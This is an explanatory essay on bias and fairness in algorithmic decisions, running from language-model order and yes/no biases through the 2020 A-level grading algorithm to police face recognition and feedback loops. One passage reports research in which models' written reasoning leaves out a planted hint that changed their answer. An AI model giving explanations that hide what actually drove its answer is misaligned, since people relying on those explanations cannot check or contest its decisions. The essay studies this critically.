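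*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the data and found no sign that each model favours its own prose. Models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected from how often all the models chose that text and how often the chooser picked machine-written text in general. The uncertainty range includes zero, and a difference of five points would almost certainly have shown up. A shared taste is arguably worse than self-preference for someone who writes her own advertisements, because she is at a disadvantage with every model. She could avoid this by paying for a good model's help, a cost Laurito and colleagues call a "gate tax".

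The order of the texts mattered too. Żatuchin showed the models each pair of texts in both orders, and counted a choice as decided by order if the model picked the first text both times or the second text both times. In the median run, order decided the choice for 40 per cent of items, and the share ranged from 8 to 84 per cent. One model picked the first text 92 per cent of the time, and another picked the second about 90 per cent of the time.

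Showing both orders stops either text from gaining an advantage, but it also hides how strong a preference is. Laurito and colleagues give the example of a model that picks the first text 80 per cent of the time regardless of content, and in the other 20 per cent of cases picks the machine-written text nine times in ten. Its overall share of machine-written choices is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 58 per cent, which looks almost neutral. (Order mattered far less in Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring audit.)

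### The word, the place on the page and the verdict

Models show the same weakness on moral questions. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' answers could change when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They concluded that earlier findings about the models' moral views could not be upheld.

Answers to yes/no questions are especially hard to interpret. If a model answers "no" when asked whether it approves of a plan, the answer may reflect disapproval of the plan, a bias towards the word "no", or a bias towards the option printed last. Huang (2026) separated these possibilities in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* by putting 20 moral dilemmas to ten recent models in many equivalent forms, for a total of 1.35 million trials.

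Let *p*₁ be the probability that a model supports the plan when "yes" expresses support ("Do you approve?"), and *p*₂ the probability when "no" expresses support ("Do you oppose?"). For a consistent model, the difference *d* = *p*₁ − *p*₂ is zero. A model that says "no" to everything never supports the plan on the first question and always supports it on the second, so *d* = −1.

Huang measured *d* with "yes" printed first and again with "no" printed first. Half the sum of the two results is the effect of the word, and half the difference is the effect of the position. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning switched off, *d* was −0.91 when "yes" came first. The word accounted for −0.70 of this and the position for −0.21, because the model also favored whichever option came last. With "no" first, the two effects oppose each other and *d* is about −0.49. Anyone who took this model's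 answers as its moral views would mostly have been measuring its bias toward the word "no".

A model can also pass this test and still be inconsistent. At its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6-Luna had a *d* of only −0.08. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied which one meant "yes", Luna tended to affirm whatever it was asked, agreeing both that it approved of a plan and that it opposed the same plan. This pull measured 0.42 out of a maximum of 1. Every model Huang tested had at least one such pull, and the newest models were not the most consistent.

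The models did have fairly stable underlying views. Their decisions in free text, as recorded by a second model, agreed well with their numerical ratings (the median correlation was 0.87). So an organisation that wants a model's judgement can avoid much of the problem by not asking for a yes or no.

### Doing nothing

People tend to judge harm they cause more harshly than equal harm they allow, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans and found that the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. In a second study, with 490 participants, every model except GPT-4o also leaned toward answering "no", which people did not.

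*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 218 pairs of scenarios. In one version of a scenario, a friend is waiting for your word before killing a badly injured deer, and the question is whether you will have him do it. In the other, he will kill the deer unless you stop him, and the question is whether you will stop him. A model that answers "no" both times has chosen inaction twice, which leaves the deer alive in the first version and dead in the second.

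| Model | Inaction both times | Action both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

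Within each family, the larger model was more consistent. Gemini had the least omission bias, but it often made the opposite mistake and intervened both times. These rates are higher than on ordinary moral questions because Lee and colleagues kept only scenarios on which different moral theories disagreed. Omission bias averaged about 30 per cent on those scenarios and 17 per cent on a random sample from the full pool.

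Because "no" always means doing nothing in this test, a model that is merely biased towards answering "no" would seem to favour inaction. Huang's results and those of Cheung and colleagues both suggest that some models have this bias.

It is also debatable whether answering "no" twice is a mistake. Many philosophers think that killing is worse than letting die, and someone who agrees could consistently refuse both to order the deer's death and to prevent it. The answers to the two versions have to match only if the difference between acting and not acting is irrelevant. Lee and colleagues give a better example of a case where it is irrelevant. A model might advise going ahead with an operation that is already scheduled but advise against scheduling the same operation for the same patient. The advice should depend on the risks and benefits, which are the same whether or not the operation is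 already scheduled.

### Stated reasons that leave out the cause

Language models can explain their answers, and many write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers test this reasoning by planting a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes one version, in which a model first answers a multiple-choice question. The researchers then repeat the question, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a different, randomly chosen option. If the model switches to that option, the hint very probably swayed it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the professor.

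Factors that influence a model's answer are often missing from its stated reasoning. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, the hint appeared in its reasoning only 25 per cent of the time. For DeepSeek R1, the figure was 39 per cent. Karvonen and Marks found the same omission in their hiring experiments, where the influence of race and sex didn't appear in the models' reasoning.

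*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because an account can leave something out without being false. A model may also mention the professor while checking its answer, even though the hint played no part in producing it. These are fair objections to using the test as a measure of honesty. But an applicant who wants to challenge a refusal can't use an explanation that omits the deciding factor, even if every sentence in it is true.

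### When a shortcut is more accurate

Psychologists call patterns such as omission bias cognitive biases, and researchers have now conducted large surveys of them in language models. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, built 30,000 tests covering 30 biases. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) reports that 45 models gave biased answers in 17.8 to 57.3 per cent of cases, and that bias was lower in larger models and with more specific prompts.

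The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued against reading such figures as rates of failure, because a shortcut that breaks a rule of ideal reasoning can be more accurate than a method that obeys it. In a 2009 article, he and Henry Brighton discuss a clothing retailer whose managers predicted that anyone who had bought nothing for nine months would not buy again. The rule leaves out how often the person used to buy, which is plainly relevant. It was right about 83 per cent of customers, while a statistical model that used the extra information was right about 75 per cent. At an online CD shop, a similar rule and the model were equally accurate.

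The reason is the same as in the bias-variance example, where halving an estimate helped. A method that weighs more information has to learn more from the data, and can mistake accidents for patterns. Waters and Honenberger say this is a serious risk when data are few or noisy, or when the system is used in a situation that differs from the one it learned from. They add that the shortcut must also point in the right direction, since an equally simple rule that wrote off customers after a week would do terribly. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* suggests deciding whether to keep a bias by how well it performs in the world.

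By that test, choosing whichever text comes first can't be justified if the order is random. Preferring polished prose may have been a reasonable shortcut when polish took effort and careful sellers produced more of it, but it stops being one when any seller can get polished prose from a chatbot in seconds. Preferring inaction can be sensible for an adviser who knows little about a situation that better-informed people have arranged. It makes less sense when the default depends only on how someone happened to word the question.

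### The A-level algorithm

Standards of reasoning exist mainly to produce good answers, so evidence that a system's answers are good can excuse a breach of those standards. That excuse is much weaker when the complaint is about what a decision-maker owes the person judged, as it was when English students protested in August 2020 against exam grades set by an algorithm.

A-levels are the exams that most English pupils take at 18 and that largely determine which university they can attend. The government cancelled them that spring because of Covid-19. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers for the grade each pupil would probably have got, and for a ranking of the school's pupils in each subject. It expected teachers to be generous, and their grades would have raised the share of A and A* results from about 25 per cent to about 38 per cent. So Ofqual used an algorithm to keep results in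 line with earlier years.

For each subject at each school, the algorithm began with *C*, the share of pupils who had received a given grade from 2017 to 2019. It then adjusted for whether this year's pupils had done better or worse than their predecessors in the exams they took at 16. If *q* is the share one would expect to get the grade on the basis of this year's earlier results, *p* is the same figure for the previous pupils, and *r* is the proportion of this year's pupils with earlier results on record, the predicted share was

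*C* + *r*(*q* − *p*).

The algorithm then handed out the grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

Suppose a school has 20 maths pupils, 18 of them with earlier results on record, and nobody at the school has got an A* in the past three years. This year's group is slightly stronger, with *q* at 4 per cent and *p* at 3. The predicted share of A* grades is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 per cent, or about a fifth of one pupil. In practice, the best mathematician in the school can't get an A*, whatever her teacher thinks. If 10 per cent of earlier pupils failed and the adjustment is zero, the two pupils at the bottom of the ranking fail, even if their teacher believes that everyone would have passed.

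Past results are too erratic to use for very small classes. Ofqual therefore relied on teachers' grades for classes of about five or fewer, and combined those grades with past results for classes of up to about 15. For larger classes, it used the teachers' rankings of pupils but not their grades. The policy was statistically sensible, but small classes are more common in private schools, so private-school pupils more often kept their teachers' generous grades.

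The algorithm lowered about 39 per cent of the teachers' grades and raised about 2 per cent. The philosophical article *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2022) reports that grades at state schools tended to go down, while pupils at private schools were more likely to see theirs go up. Compared with 2019, the share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 2.0 at comprehensives, the standard type of state school. After four days of protest, the government gave every pupil the higher of the teacher's grade and the algorithm's.

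Part of the complaint was about error, since a school can improve faster than its record suggests, and part was about unequal treatment. Even if the national totals were the same as the exams would have produced, that wouldn't reassure our mathematician, because totals stay the same when two pupils swap grades. And even if she would have had a bad day and got the same grade in the exam, she could still say that the exam would have given her the chance to earn an A*, and that the algorithm took that chance away because of how other people did in earlier years.

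Ofqual made the serious point that relying on teachers' grades is unfair too. A pupil with a strict teacher would get a lower grade than an equally good pupil with a lenient one, and the final grades did not correct for this. Both methods were flawed, but the teachers' grades at least depended on the pupil's own work.

### Being judged as an individual

The mathematician's complaint is often put as a right to be judged as an individual. That right is harder to define than it seems, because even an exam generalises, from three hours of work to everything a pupil knows. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer has argued that decisions which seem to be about one person nearly always rest on generalisations, so a ban on generalisations would rule out most such decisions.

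According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schauer and Lippert-Rasmussen also hold that equality sometimes requires ignoring differences between individuals. For example, a racing driver could safely go faster than the rest of us, but few people think she has a right to a higher speed limit.

Lippert-Rasmussen has suggested that treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, including statistics. The A-level algorithm fails even this permissive standard. In large classes it discarded the teacher's grade, and it used pupils' earlier exam results only to adjust the forecast for the whole group.

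Eidelson's account is more demanding. He allows statistics about groups, as long as the decision-maker also pays attention to how the person's own choices set them apart. Suppose an insurer knows a young man's age, district and occupation, and the accident records of thousands of people like him. More data of the same kind would bring the insurer closer to Lippert-Rasmussen's standard, but to meet Eidelson's, the insurer would also need to look at how the young man drives. Eidelson's standard seems closer to what the pupils wanted. How hard they had worked over two years affected their grades only through their place in a ranking.

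### Being told why

Pupils also couldn't see how their grades had been decided. Ofqual had consulted on the general approach but didn't publish the full method until results day.

People who ask for an explanation may want different things. A bank that refuses a loan could tell the applicant that its model learned from 50,000 past loans and passed an audit, which helps her judge whether to trust the system. It could tell her that her existing debts counted most against her, so that she can check them for mistakes. Or it could tell her that she would have got the loan with £2,000 less debt, which gives her something to aim for.

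The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on "informed self-advocacy". People need to know how an institution will decide so that they can act accordingly, and how it did decide so that they can correct mistakes. Publishing the method on results day came too late for people to act on it. Renée Jorgensen similarly argues that people are entitled to know which factors may affect their scores, so that they can make informed choices. She thinks this matters most in criminal law, because law is legitimate only if it is public. Courts that rely on COMPAS's secret calculations would have difficulty meeting that standard.

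If explanations are valuable only for finding errors, a very accurate system might not need to provide them. Some people think that respect requires giving reasons anyway. Vredenburgh's account falls between these positions, because explanations help people plan their lives even when the system makes no mistakes.

People can't always explain their own decisions either. A bank manager may not know why she distrusted an applicant, and may sincerely give a reason that had nothing to do with it. This is a common objection to criticizing AI systems as black boxes, but it is a reason to check people's explanations too, not to accept worse ones from machines. The planted hints show how to check a language model's explanations. If the model says it refused a loan because of debt, the bank can lower the debt in the application, keep everything else the same and see whether the answer changes. This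 is difficult to do with a manager, because she will remember the first application.

### Being judged by a person

Some people would object to a machine deciding their case even if it were accurate and explained itself well. Linda Eggert argues that this objection should be taken seriously because machines are not bound by moral duties and lack "moral receptiveness", the ability to appreciate the moral side of what they do. In an example from *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a system that issues speeding fines gives the same fine to someone racing to see a sick relative in hospital as to anyone else. A police officer might let the driver off, and would at least understand the request for leniency.

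But the same openness to circumstances also lets prejudice in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study by Alex Albright of judges who received bail recommendations based on risk scores. The judges departed from the recommendations and demanded cash bail more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Mercy for the worried driver may likewise depend on whether the officer finds the driver sympathetic.

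Eggert's points support having a person who can be moved by an unusual case and who has to answer for the result. That person doesn't have to make every decision. Drivers could get automatic fines with a right of appeal to a person, which would also give them the hearing the law often demands. But for the appeal to be real, someone has to look at the individual case. People were responsible for the A-level algorithm from start to finish, and every grade drew on a teacher's ranking, but no official had looked at any particular pupil's work.

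### Arbitrary decisions and shared models

Another complaint is that a decision is arbitrary. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* sets out three meanings of the word that Creel and Hellman distinguish: unpredictable, unconstrained by a rule fixed in advance, and made without a good reason. A finished model usually avoids the first two faults because it can apply the same rule to everyone. It can often seem to avoid the third too, because with enough data almost any trait will correlate with something. The bank that marked down people named Jamila had a rule, followed it consistently and could point to past defaults as its reason.

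Creel and Hellman think the rejected applicant's complaint depends on whether every other lender turns her down too. Shared models make this more likely. Suppose ten lenders each wrongly reject 10 per cent of good applicants, and each of 100,000 good applicants tries all ten.

| How the lenders decide | Chance that a good applicant is rejected by all ten | Good applicants shut out, of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
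| Ten models with independent errors | 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion | almost certainly none |
| Two models, each used by five lenders | 0.1², or one in a hundred | about 1,000 |
| One model used by all ten | one in ten | about 10,000 |

In every row, the lenders make about 100,000 wrong rejections between them, but these are spread differently across applicants. When the lenders' errors are independent, a typical good applicant is turned down once and borrows elsewhere. If the lenders share a model, most good applicants are never wrongly rejected, but about a tenth are rejected by every lender.

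Lenders that buy different software can still make linked errors, because the software may rely on the same data. If one good applicant in a hundred has a false debt on the credit file that all ten lenders use, and all ten reject her for it, a good applicant's chance of being shut out is at least one in a hundred, which is a hundred million times the figure in the table's first row.

No lender using the shared model makes more mistakes than it would with its own model, so it is hard to say which lender has wronged the person they all reject. A regulator who looks across the whole market seems better placed to act. Rejecting people at random would be completely arbitrary, yet if all ten lenders did so independently, at the same rate, almost nobody would be rejected by all of them. This fits Creel and Hellman's view well. Still, someone refused by a lottery may feel that the lender owed her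 at least a look at her application, and their account doesn't cover that complaint.

A rule can also become exclusionary just because of what people use it for. Stinson describes how Toronto-area school boards assigned children to online classes in alphabetical order in 2020. This would have been harmless if the boards had hired enough teachers, but they had not, and children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons. Alphabetical order is just as arbitrary at a conference registration desk, but nobody loses anything by it there.

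When there is only one decision-maker, its mistakes exclude people from the start. A student refused an A* by Ofqual's algorithm could not apply to another regulator for one, so on Creel and Hellman's view a public body with a monopoly has more reason to worry about arbitrary errors than one lender among many.

### Is a faulty process an asymmetry?

Some process faults are plainly asymmetries. If swapping the order of two texts changes which one the system chooses, the system treats the first position differently from the second. Other faults are less clearly asymmetries. In the November 2024 preprint of *AI biases as asymmetries*, Waters and Honenberger imagine a hotel concierge, John, who sees that many of his guests hold medical licences. All practising doctors have such licences, so he concludes that these guests are practising doctors, but most are researchers attending a conference.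 John makes a logical error, but he treats all the guests with licences alike.

The preprint lists John's mistake as a bias of process, but later argues that calling the violation of a process ideal a "bias" "seems incorrect" if the ideal is not itself a symmetry standard. By that argument, John is probably bad at logic rather than biased. The 2025 journal version of *AI biases as asymmetries* omits the argument and counts process biases as asymmetries between an ideal way of operating and the actual one. But any failure to meet a standard is a mismatch of that sort, including a burglar's failure to obey the law. If that is enough for an asymmetry, Waters and Honenberger have returned to Danks and London's broad definition, which they rejected, so the preprint's narrower view seems better.

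But more faults of reasoning break a symmetry than one might expect. The diagnostic system that rates "flu with fever" as more likely than "flu", say at 15 per cent against 10, gives one condition two different probabilities depending on the wording. "Flu" describes the same condition as "flu, with or without fever", which must get at least 15 per cent because it includes every case of flu with fever.

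Most of what people are owed by a decision process can be denied to everyone equally. A benefits office that refuses to give anyone reasons treats all its applicants the same, and so does a court that denies everyone a hearing. Both are at fault, even though neither creates an asymmetry. Such faults can still be grounds for objecting to an asymmetry, as when two equally good mathematicians get different grades and the difference is wrong because of how the algorithm arrived at it. But an auditor who examines a process only after finding a difference between people will miss faults like the benefits office's.

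## Where each fault enters, from choosing the problem to using the output

Two systems can show the same fault for different reasons and need different repairs. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes a medical researcher whose model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She adds records of women who had heart attacks, retrains the model, and it improves. A colleague has a hiring model that rates few women as suitable. He adds more women to his data, but nothing changes. The medical model had too few examples of women, whereas the hiring model had learned from ratings by people who marked women down, and the new records contained the same biased ratings.

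Tracing a fault requires a list of the stages. One then changes a single stage, leaves the others alone and sees whether the fault goes away. Researchers studying the health-spending system did this when they changed only the outcome it predicted.

### Three maps

In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum define bias as systematic and unfair discrimination, and sort it by origin. Pre-existing bias comes from society or from the designers' own attitudes. Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology, such as a screen too small to show every option. Emergent bias appears in use, for example when a system gives written instructions to people who can't read.

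The map is hard to apply to some newer cases. Stinson gives the example of Street Bump, a phone app that detected bumps in the road while people drove and reported them to the office that allocates repairs. Wealthier neighbourhoods have more smartphones, so they sent more reports. This bias could count as pre-existing (smartphone ownership is unequal), technical (the app needs a certain kind of phone) or emergent (the users differed from those the designers expected).

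Suresh and Guttag go by stage instead. Their first version, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, had six sources of harm, and the later one has seven:

- historical bias: the data are accurate, but the world they describe is unjust
- representation bias: the data include too few people of some kind
- measurement bias: the stand-in is a poor measure of the target, or worse for some groups
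- learning bias: choices made in training widen the gaps in performance
- aggregation bias: one model serves groups that need different ones
- evaluation bias: the developer tests on the wrong people or with the wrong measure
- deployment bias: people use or interpret the output in ways that don't suit it

Classifying faults by where they enter is more useful to developers, because each source gives them something to check. But it doesn't explain what is wrong with the result. Historical bias, for example, may involve no error.

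The grid in Waters and Honenberger's *AI biases as asymmetries* covers the stages from choosing a model to making decisions based on its output. For each entry, it lists the asymmetry, the ground for objecting and a possible response. Its verdicts still need arguments from elsewhere. Waters and Honenberger accept a prostate cancer model with more false positives among men than among women, but reject a reoffending model with more false positives among Black Americans than among white ones. Although both gaps are in the false positive rate, the first verdict is trivial to justify because women don't have prostates, while the second depends on everything that was in dispute over COMPAS.

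The table below crosses a shorter list of stages with the three grounds. Most of the examples come from these authors.

| Stage | Erroneous representation | Unfair treatment | Violation of a process ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | A hospital predicts spending in order to find ill patients | A university awards aid by predicted first-year grades, although minority students face extra difficulties that year | A team picks a chatbot out of habit when another tool would be more accurate |
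| Collecting data | One of four field workers records inflated values | A lender's records date from decades of discrimination | The mood of the person labelling pictures affects the labels |
| Training | One cut-off for a blood test misjudges a small group | A rule that minimises total distance puts both clinics far from a minority | A language model repeats the commonest answer instead of a better one |
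| Testing | Test photographs of mostly light-skinned people hide errors about others | – | A developer tests a model on the data it learned from |
| Using the output | A city applies a model built on another city's residents | A bank uses an accurate score in a way that compounds an injustice | Nurses trust a machine's diagnosis more than its record warrants |
| Reusing the results as data | Police records reflect where earlier records sent the patrols | Popular films crowd out films by minorities | A developer treats text from older models as human testimony |

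The cell is empty because a test doesn't give people anything or take anything away from them. A bad test can still fail to catch unfair treatment.

Fazelpour and Danks (2021) discuss the university example in *Algorithmic bias* and point out that the first row can change with how the university uses the predicted grades. Students with low predicted grades lose out if the university uses the predictions to allocate places, but gain if it uses them to allocate tutoring.

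### Can an algorithm be the source?

In June 2020 a tool that sharpens blurry photographs turned a recognisable picture of Barack Obama into one of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that "ML [machine learning] systems are biased when data is biased". He wrote that the tool had learned from mostly white faces, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African.

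Stinson argues that the algorithm can be at fault too. She uses "algorithm" to mean a set of rules for a particular task, which is more than mathematics alone but less than a whole system in use. One of her examples is *k*-means, a standard method that divides data into *k* clusters and places a centre in each to keep the points as close as possible to their centres. If there are only two centres for a large, spread-out group and a small, distant one, both centres can end up in the large group.

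A simplified version uses clinics on a straight road. Fifty people from the majority live at kilometre 0, another 50 at kilometre 10, and five people from a minority at kilometre 20. A planner places two clinics to minimise the total distance everyone travels, which puts them at kilometres 0 and 10. The majority travel nowhere and the minority travel 10 km each, for a total of 50 km. The data are complete and accurate.

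If the planner instead minimises the average distance for whichever group is worse off, the second clinic moves to about kilometre 16.7 and both groups travel 3.3 km on average, but the total distance rises to 350 km. How far each group travels therefore depends on the planner's rule, which is enough for Stinson's point. The first plan isn't necessarily unfair, though, since making 50 people travel much further to help five is not obviously better.

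LeCun's view seems right about many face systems, where a large part of the problem is that some faces are missing from the data. In the argument that followed his post, he also listed a model's design, objective and deployment as causes of bias, so the disagreement is smaller than the slogan makes it seem.

### Where a fault lies and who is responsible

Stinson separates the question of where in the system a fault lies from the question of who, if anyone, is to blame for it. The planner's algorithm can therefore be at fault even though a person chose its rule. Similarly, a fault in the data doesn't show whether the people who collected them were careless, and a model can be unsound even if its programmer had good intentions.

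Her Toronto example, in which children with surnames late in the alphabet waited longest for an online teacher, shows the difference between the two. In the 2000 US census, 6.8 per cent of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had a surname beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75 per cent of white people. The fault lay in using alphabetical order to ration scarce online teachers, and correcting the data could not have fixed it because the list of names was already correct.

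It is less clear who was responsible. Stinson borrows a distinction from the philosopher Heather Douglas. People are reckless if they knowingly create an unreasonable risk, and negligent if they don't notice one they should have noticed. The school boards apparently didn't foresee the result, and Stinson thinks it is hard to say whether they should have. But the duty to repair a fault can fall on someone who wasn't to blame for it, and here the boards were the ones who could reorder the list.

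### Face recognition: the photographs and the tests

Face recognition went wrong at several of these stages. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that guess whether a face is a man's or a woman's. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The table shows each system's error rate.

| System | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
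|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |

Part of the fault lay in testing. In two standard collections of test photographs, about 80 and 86 per cent of the people had lighter skin, so a system could score well overall while failing on many darker-skinned women. A follow-up the year after the results were published found that the three companies had reduced their systems' error rates for darker-skinned women by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points.

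These figures are out of date, and they come from systems that guess a person's sex, whereas police searches try to identify the person. To identify someone, a system turns each face into a list of numbers and calculates how similar two lists are. It reports a match if the similarity is above a threshold, so a false positive is a match between two different people.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested this kind of system in 2019, using 189 algorithms and about 18 million photographs. False positives were often 10 to 100 times more common for some groups than for others. In US police photographs, the rates were highest for American Indians and also elevated for Black and Asian people. Misses varied much less between groups. Many algorithms did badly on East Asian faces, but several from Chinese developers did not. NIST didn't test the cause, but we would expect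 this pattern if the training photographs mattered. A system trained on few faces from a group will be worse at telling those faces apart, so it will give high similarity scores to photographs of different people from that group.

Some of the more accurate search algorithms showed no detectable gap in false positives, so the gap is not inevitable. NIST still publishes results by group for individual algorithms, so a police force can check a product before buying it.

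### The threshold

The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test by the National Physical Laboratory concerns the tool that British police use to search for a suspect's face in the Police National Database. They make about 25,000 searches a month among some 19 million photographs of people taken in custody. With so many comparisons, even tiny error rates matter. If a stranger's photograph has a one in 100 million chance of passing the threshold, the chance that at least one of 19 million will pass is

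1 − (1 − 1/100,000,000)^19,000,000 ≈ 17 per cent.

The laboratory measured how often a search for someone who isn't in the database returns a match. A news report in the AI Incident Database gives the rates at a lower threshold.

| Person searched for | False positive rate | Wrong results in 10,000 such searches |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 4 |
| Asian | 4.0% | 400 |
| Black | 5.5% | 550 |

The laboratory also found a rate of 9.9 per cent for Black women and 0.4 per cent for Black men, so comparing by race alone hides who is most affected. The rates in daily use may differ. The Home Office says that at the setting police use, the tool is more likely to wrongly include some groups only "in a limited set of circumstances", and that it finds the right person in over 99 per cent of searches if that person is in the database.

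Raising the threshold reduces false positives but also loses some true matches. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold, at which the gap was much smaller. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained about getting too few leads, and the chiefs reversed the change the next month.

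At 25,000 searches a month, that difference is about 10,500 searches with a possible match. Some of the lost matches were presumably innocent people, and others were offenders whose victims had an interest in the police finding them. The published figures don't separate the two. Changing the threshold therefore moves harm between groups of people even if the algorithm and data stay the same. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* describes a 2023 test of a different system that found the same pattern, with a significant excess of false positives among Black people only at lower thresholds.

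The episode looks worse after September 2024 than before, by Douglas's distinction. Until then the police could say that they didn't know about the problem, though they might have been negligent in not testing for it. Afterwards they knew about the risk, so the question is whether it was reasonable to take. The data protection regulator, the ICO, could not ask that question because nobody had told it about the problem. A deputy commissioner calls this disappointing in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

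### From a match to an arrest

The Home Office defends the algorithm by saying that it makes no decisions. A trained operator and then an investigating officer must look at each match and find other evidence before acting on it. If they always did so, a false match would usually do the innocent person little harm.

In November 2026 police inspectors reported on how well these checks worked. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises The Guardian's coverage, some investigators didn't know that a match is a lead, not evidence. Some made too few further enquiries before acting, and in a few cases officers acted inappropriately because they relied too heavily on matches. Some users also searched with pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. These findings considerably weaken the Home Office's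 defence.

The inspectors also found that police had kept custody photographs they should have deleted. Keeping them affects who can be wrongly matched, because a search can only pick out someone whose photograph is in the database. Suppose two groups have 100,000 members each, and police hold photographs of 20,000 people from the first and 5,000 from the second. If every photograph is equally likely to cause a false match, the first group will still have four times as many people wrongly matched.

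By January 2025, The Washington Post had counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States that followed face recognition matches. One was the arrest of Robert Williams, a Black man from the Detroit area. A search matched a poor still from a shop's security camera with his driving licence photograph. Police then showed a line-up of photographs that included his to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video, and she picked him out. Police held him for about 30 hours in January 2020 for a theft he had nothing to do with.

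The line-up wasn't independent of the face-recognition match. The search had already looked through a huge collection for the face most like the one in the video, so anyone comparing six photographs with that video would probably choose the same man. A more accurate algorithm would make such cases rarer, but it wouldn't make the line-up better evidence, and officers might trust it more. Detroit settled with Williams in 2024, and its police may no longer arrest people based solely on a match or on a match followed directly by a line-up.

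By November 2025, British police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, according to Wilding and Boffey, but nobody knows how many people police had questioned after a false match.

### A difference nobody chose

In each of these cases, somebody could have examined the faulty part. In 2019, however, the economists Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker reported a gap that came from a market. They placed a Facebook advertisement for careers in science and technology in 191 countries and asked Facebook to show it to both men and women. It reached over 20 per cent more men than women.

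The advertisement was shown to fewer women than men because advertising to women was more expensive. Facebook sells each space by auction, and other advertisers pay more to reach women, especially young women, because they make many household purchases. The gap does not seem to have come from the system learning that women were less interested, since women who saw the advertisement were more likely than men to click on it. The gap was also no wider in countries where women had fewer opportunities.

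For example, suppose the careers advertiser bids 50 cents in every auction. If rivals outbid it in 40 per cent of auctions for a man's attention and 50 per cent of those for a woman's, it wins 60 of every hundred auctions for men and 50 of every hundred for women. It therefore reaches 20 per cent more men than women, although both the advertiser and the auctioneer treat every auction alike.

This gap doesn't depend on any false belief about women, and a test that swapped a user's sex while keeping all the bids the same wouldn't detect it. Any complaint would be that women hear about fewer careers because shops value their attention. Whether that is unfair depends partly on how much one advertisement matters. But the case for fixing the gap doesn't depend on blaming anyone. The shops did nothing wrong and the careers advertiser couldn't see the other bids, while Facebook could see the result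 and change the auction. In a 2022 settlement with the US government about housing advertisements, its parent company, Meta, agreed to build a system that makes the audience that sees an advertisement more like the audience eligible to see it.

### When results become data

A small difference can grow if a system's results affect the data it uses next. Suresh and Guttag describe a factory that watches the workers at one site more closely, records more mistakes there and therefore watches them more closely still.

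The same can happen with police patrols. Suppose two districts each have 100 offences a month, and every patrol records five of them. The police happen to start with six patrols in the north and four in the south. Each month they move one patrol to the district with more recorded offences.

| Month | Patrols, north | Patrols, south | Recorded offences, north | Recorded offences, south |
|---|---|---|---|---|
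| 1 | 6 | 4 | 30 | 20 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 35 | 15 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 40 | 10 |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | 45 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

By the fifth month the records show no crime in the south. Every record is correct, and each month's figures seem to confirm the previous decision.

Whether the difference grows depends on the rule for assigning patrols. If the police instead divide the patrols in proportion to recorded offences, the north gets 30/50 of them, which is six again, so the accidental difference persists without growing. If residents of each district also report 40 offences a month that the patrols miss, the first month's totals are 70 and 60. The north's share of the ten patrols then falls to 5.4, then to 5.1, and continues toward five. The residents' reports gradually correct the error because they don't depend on where the patrols go.

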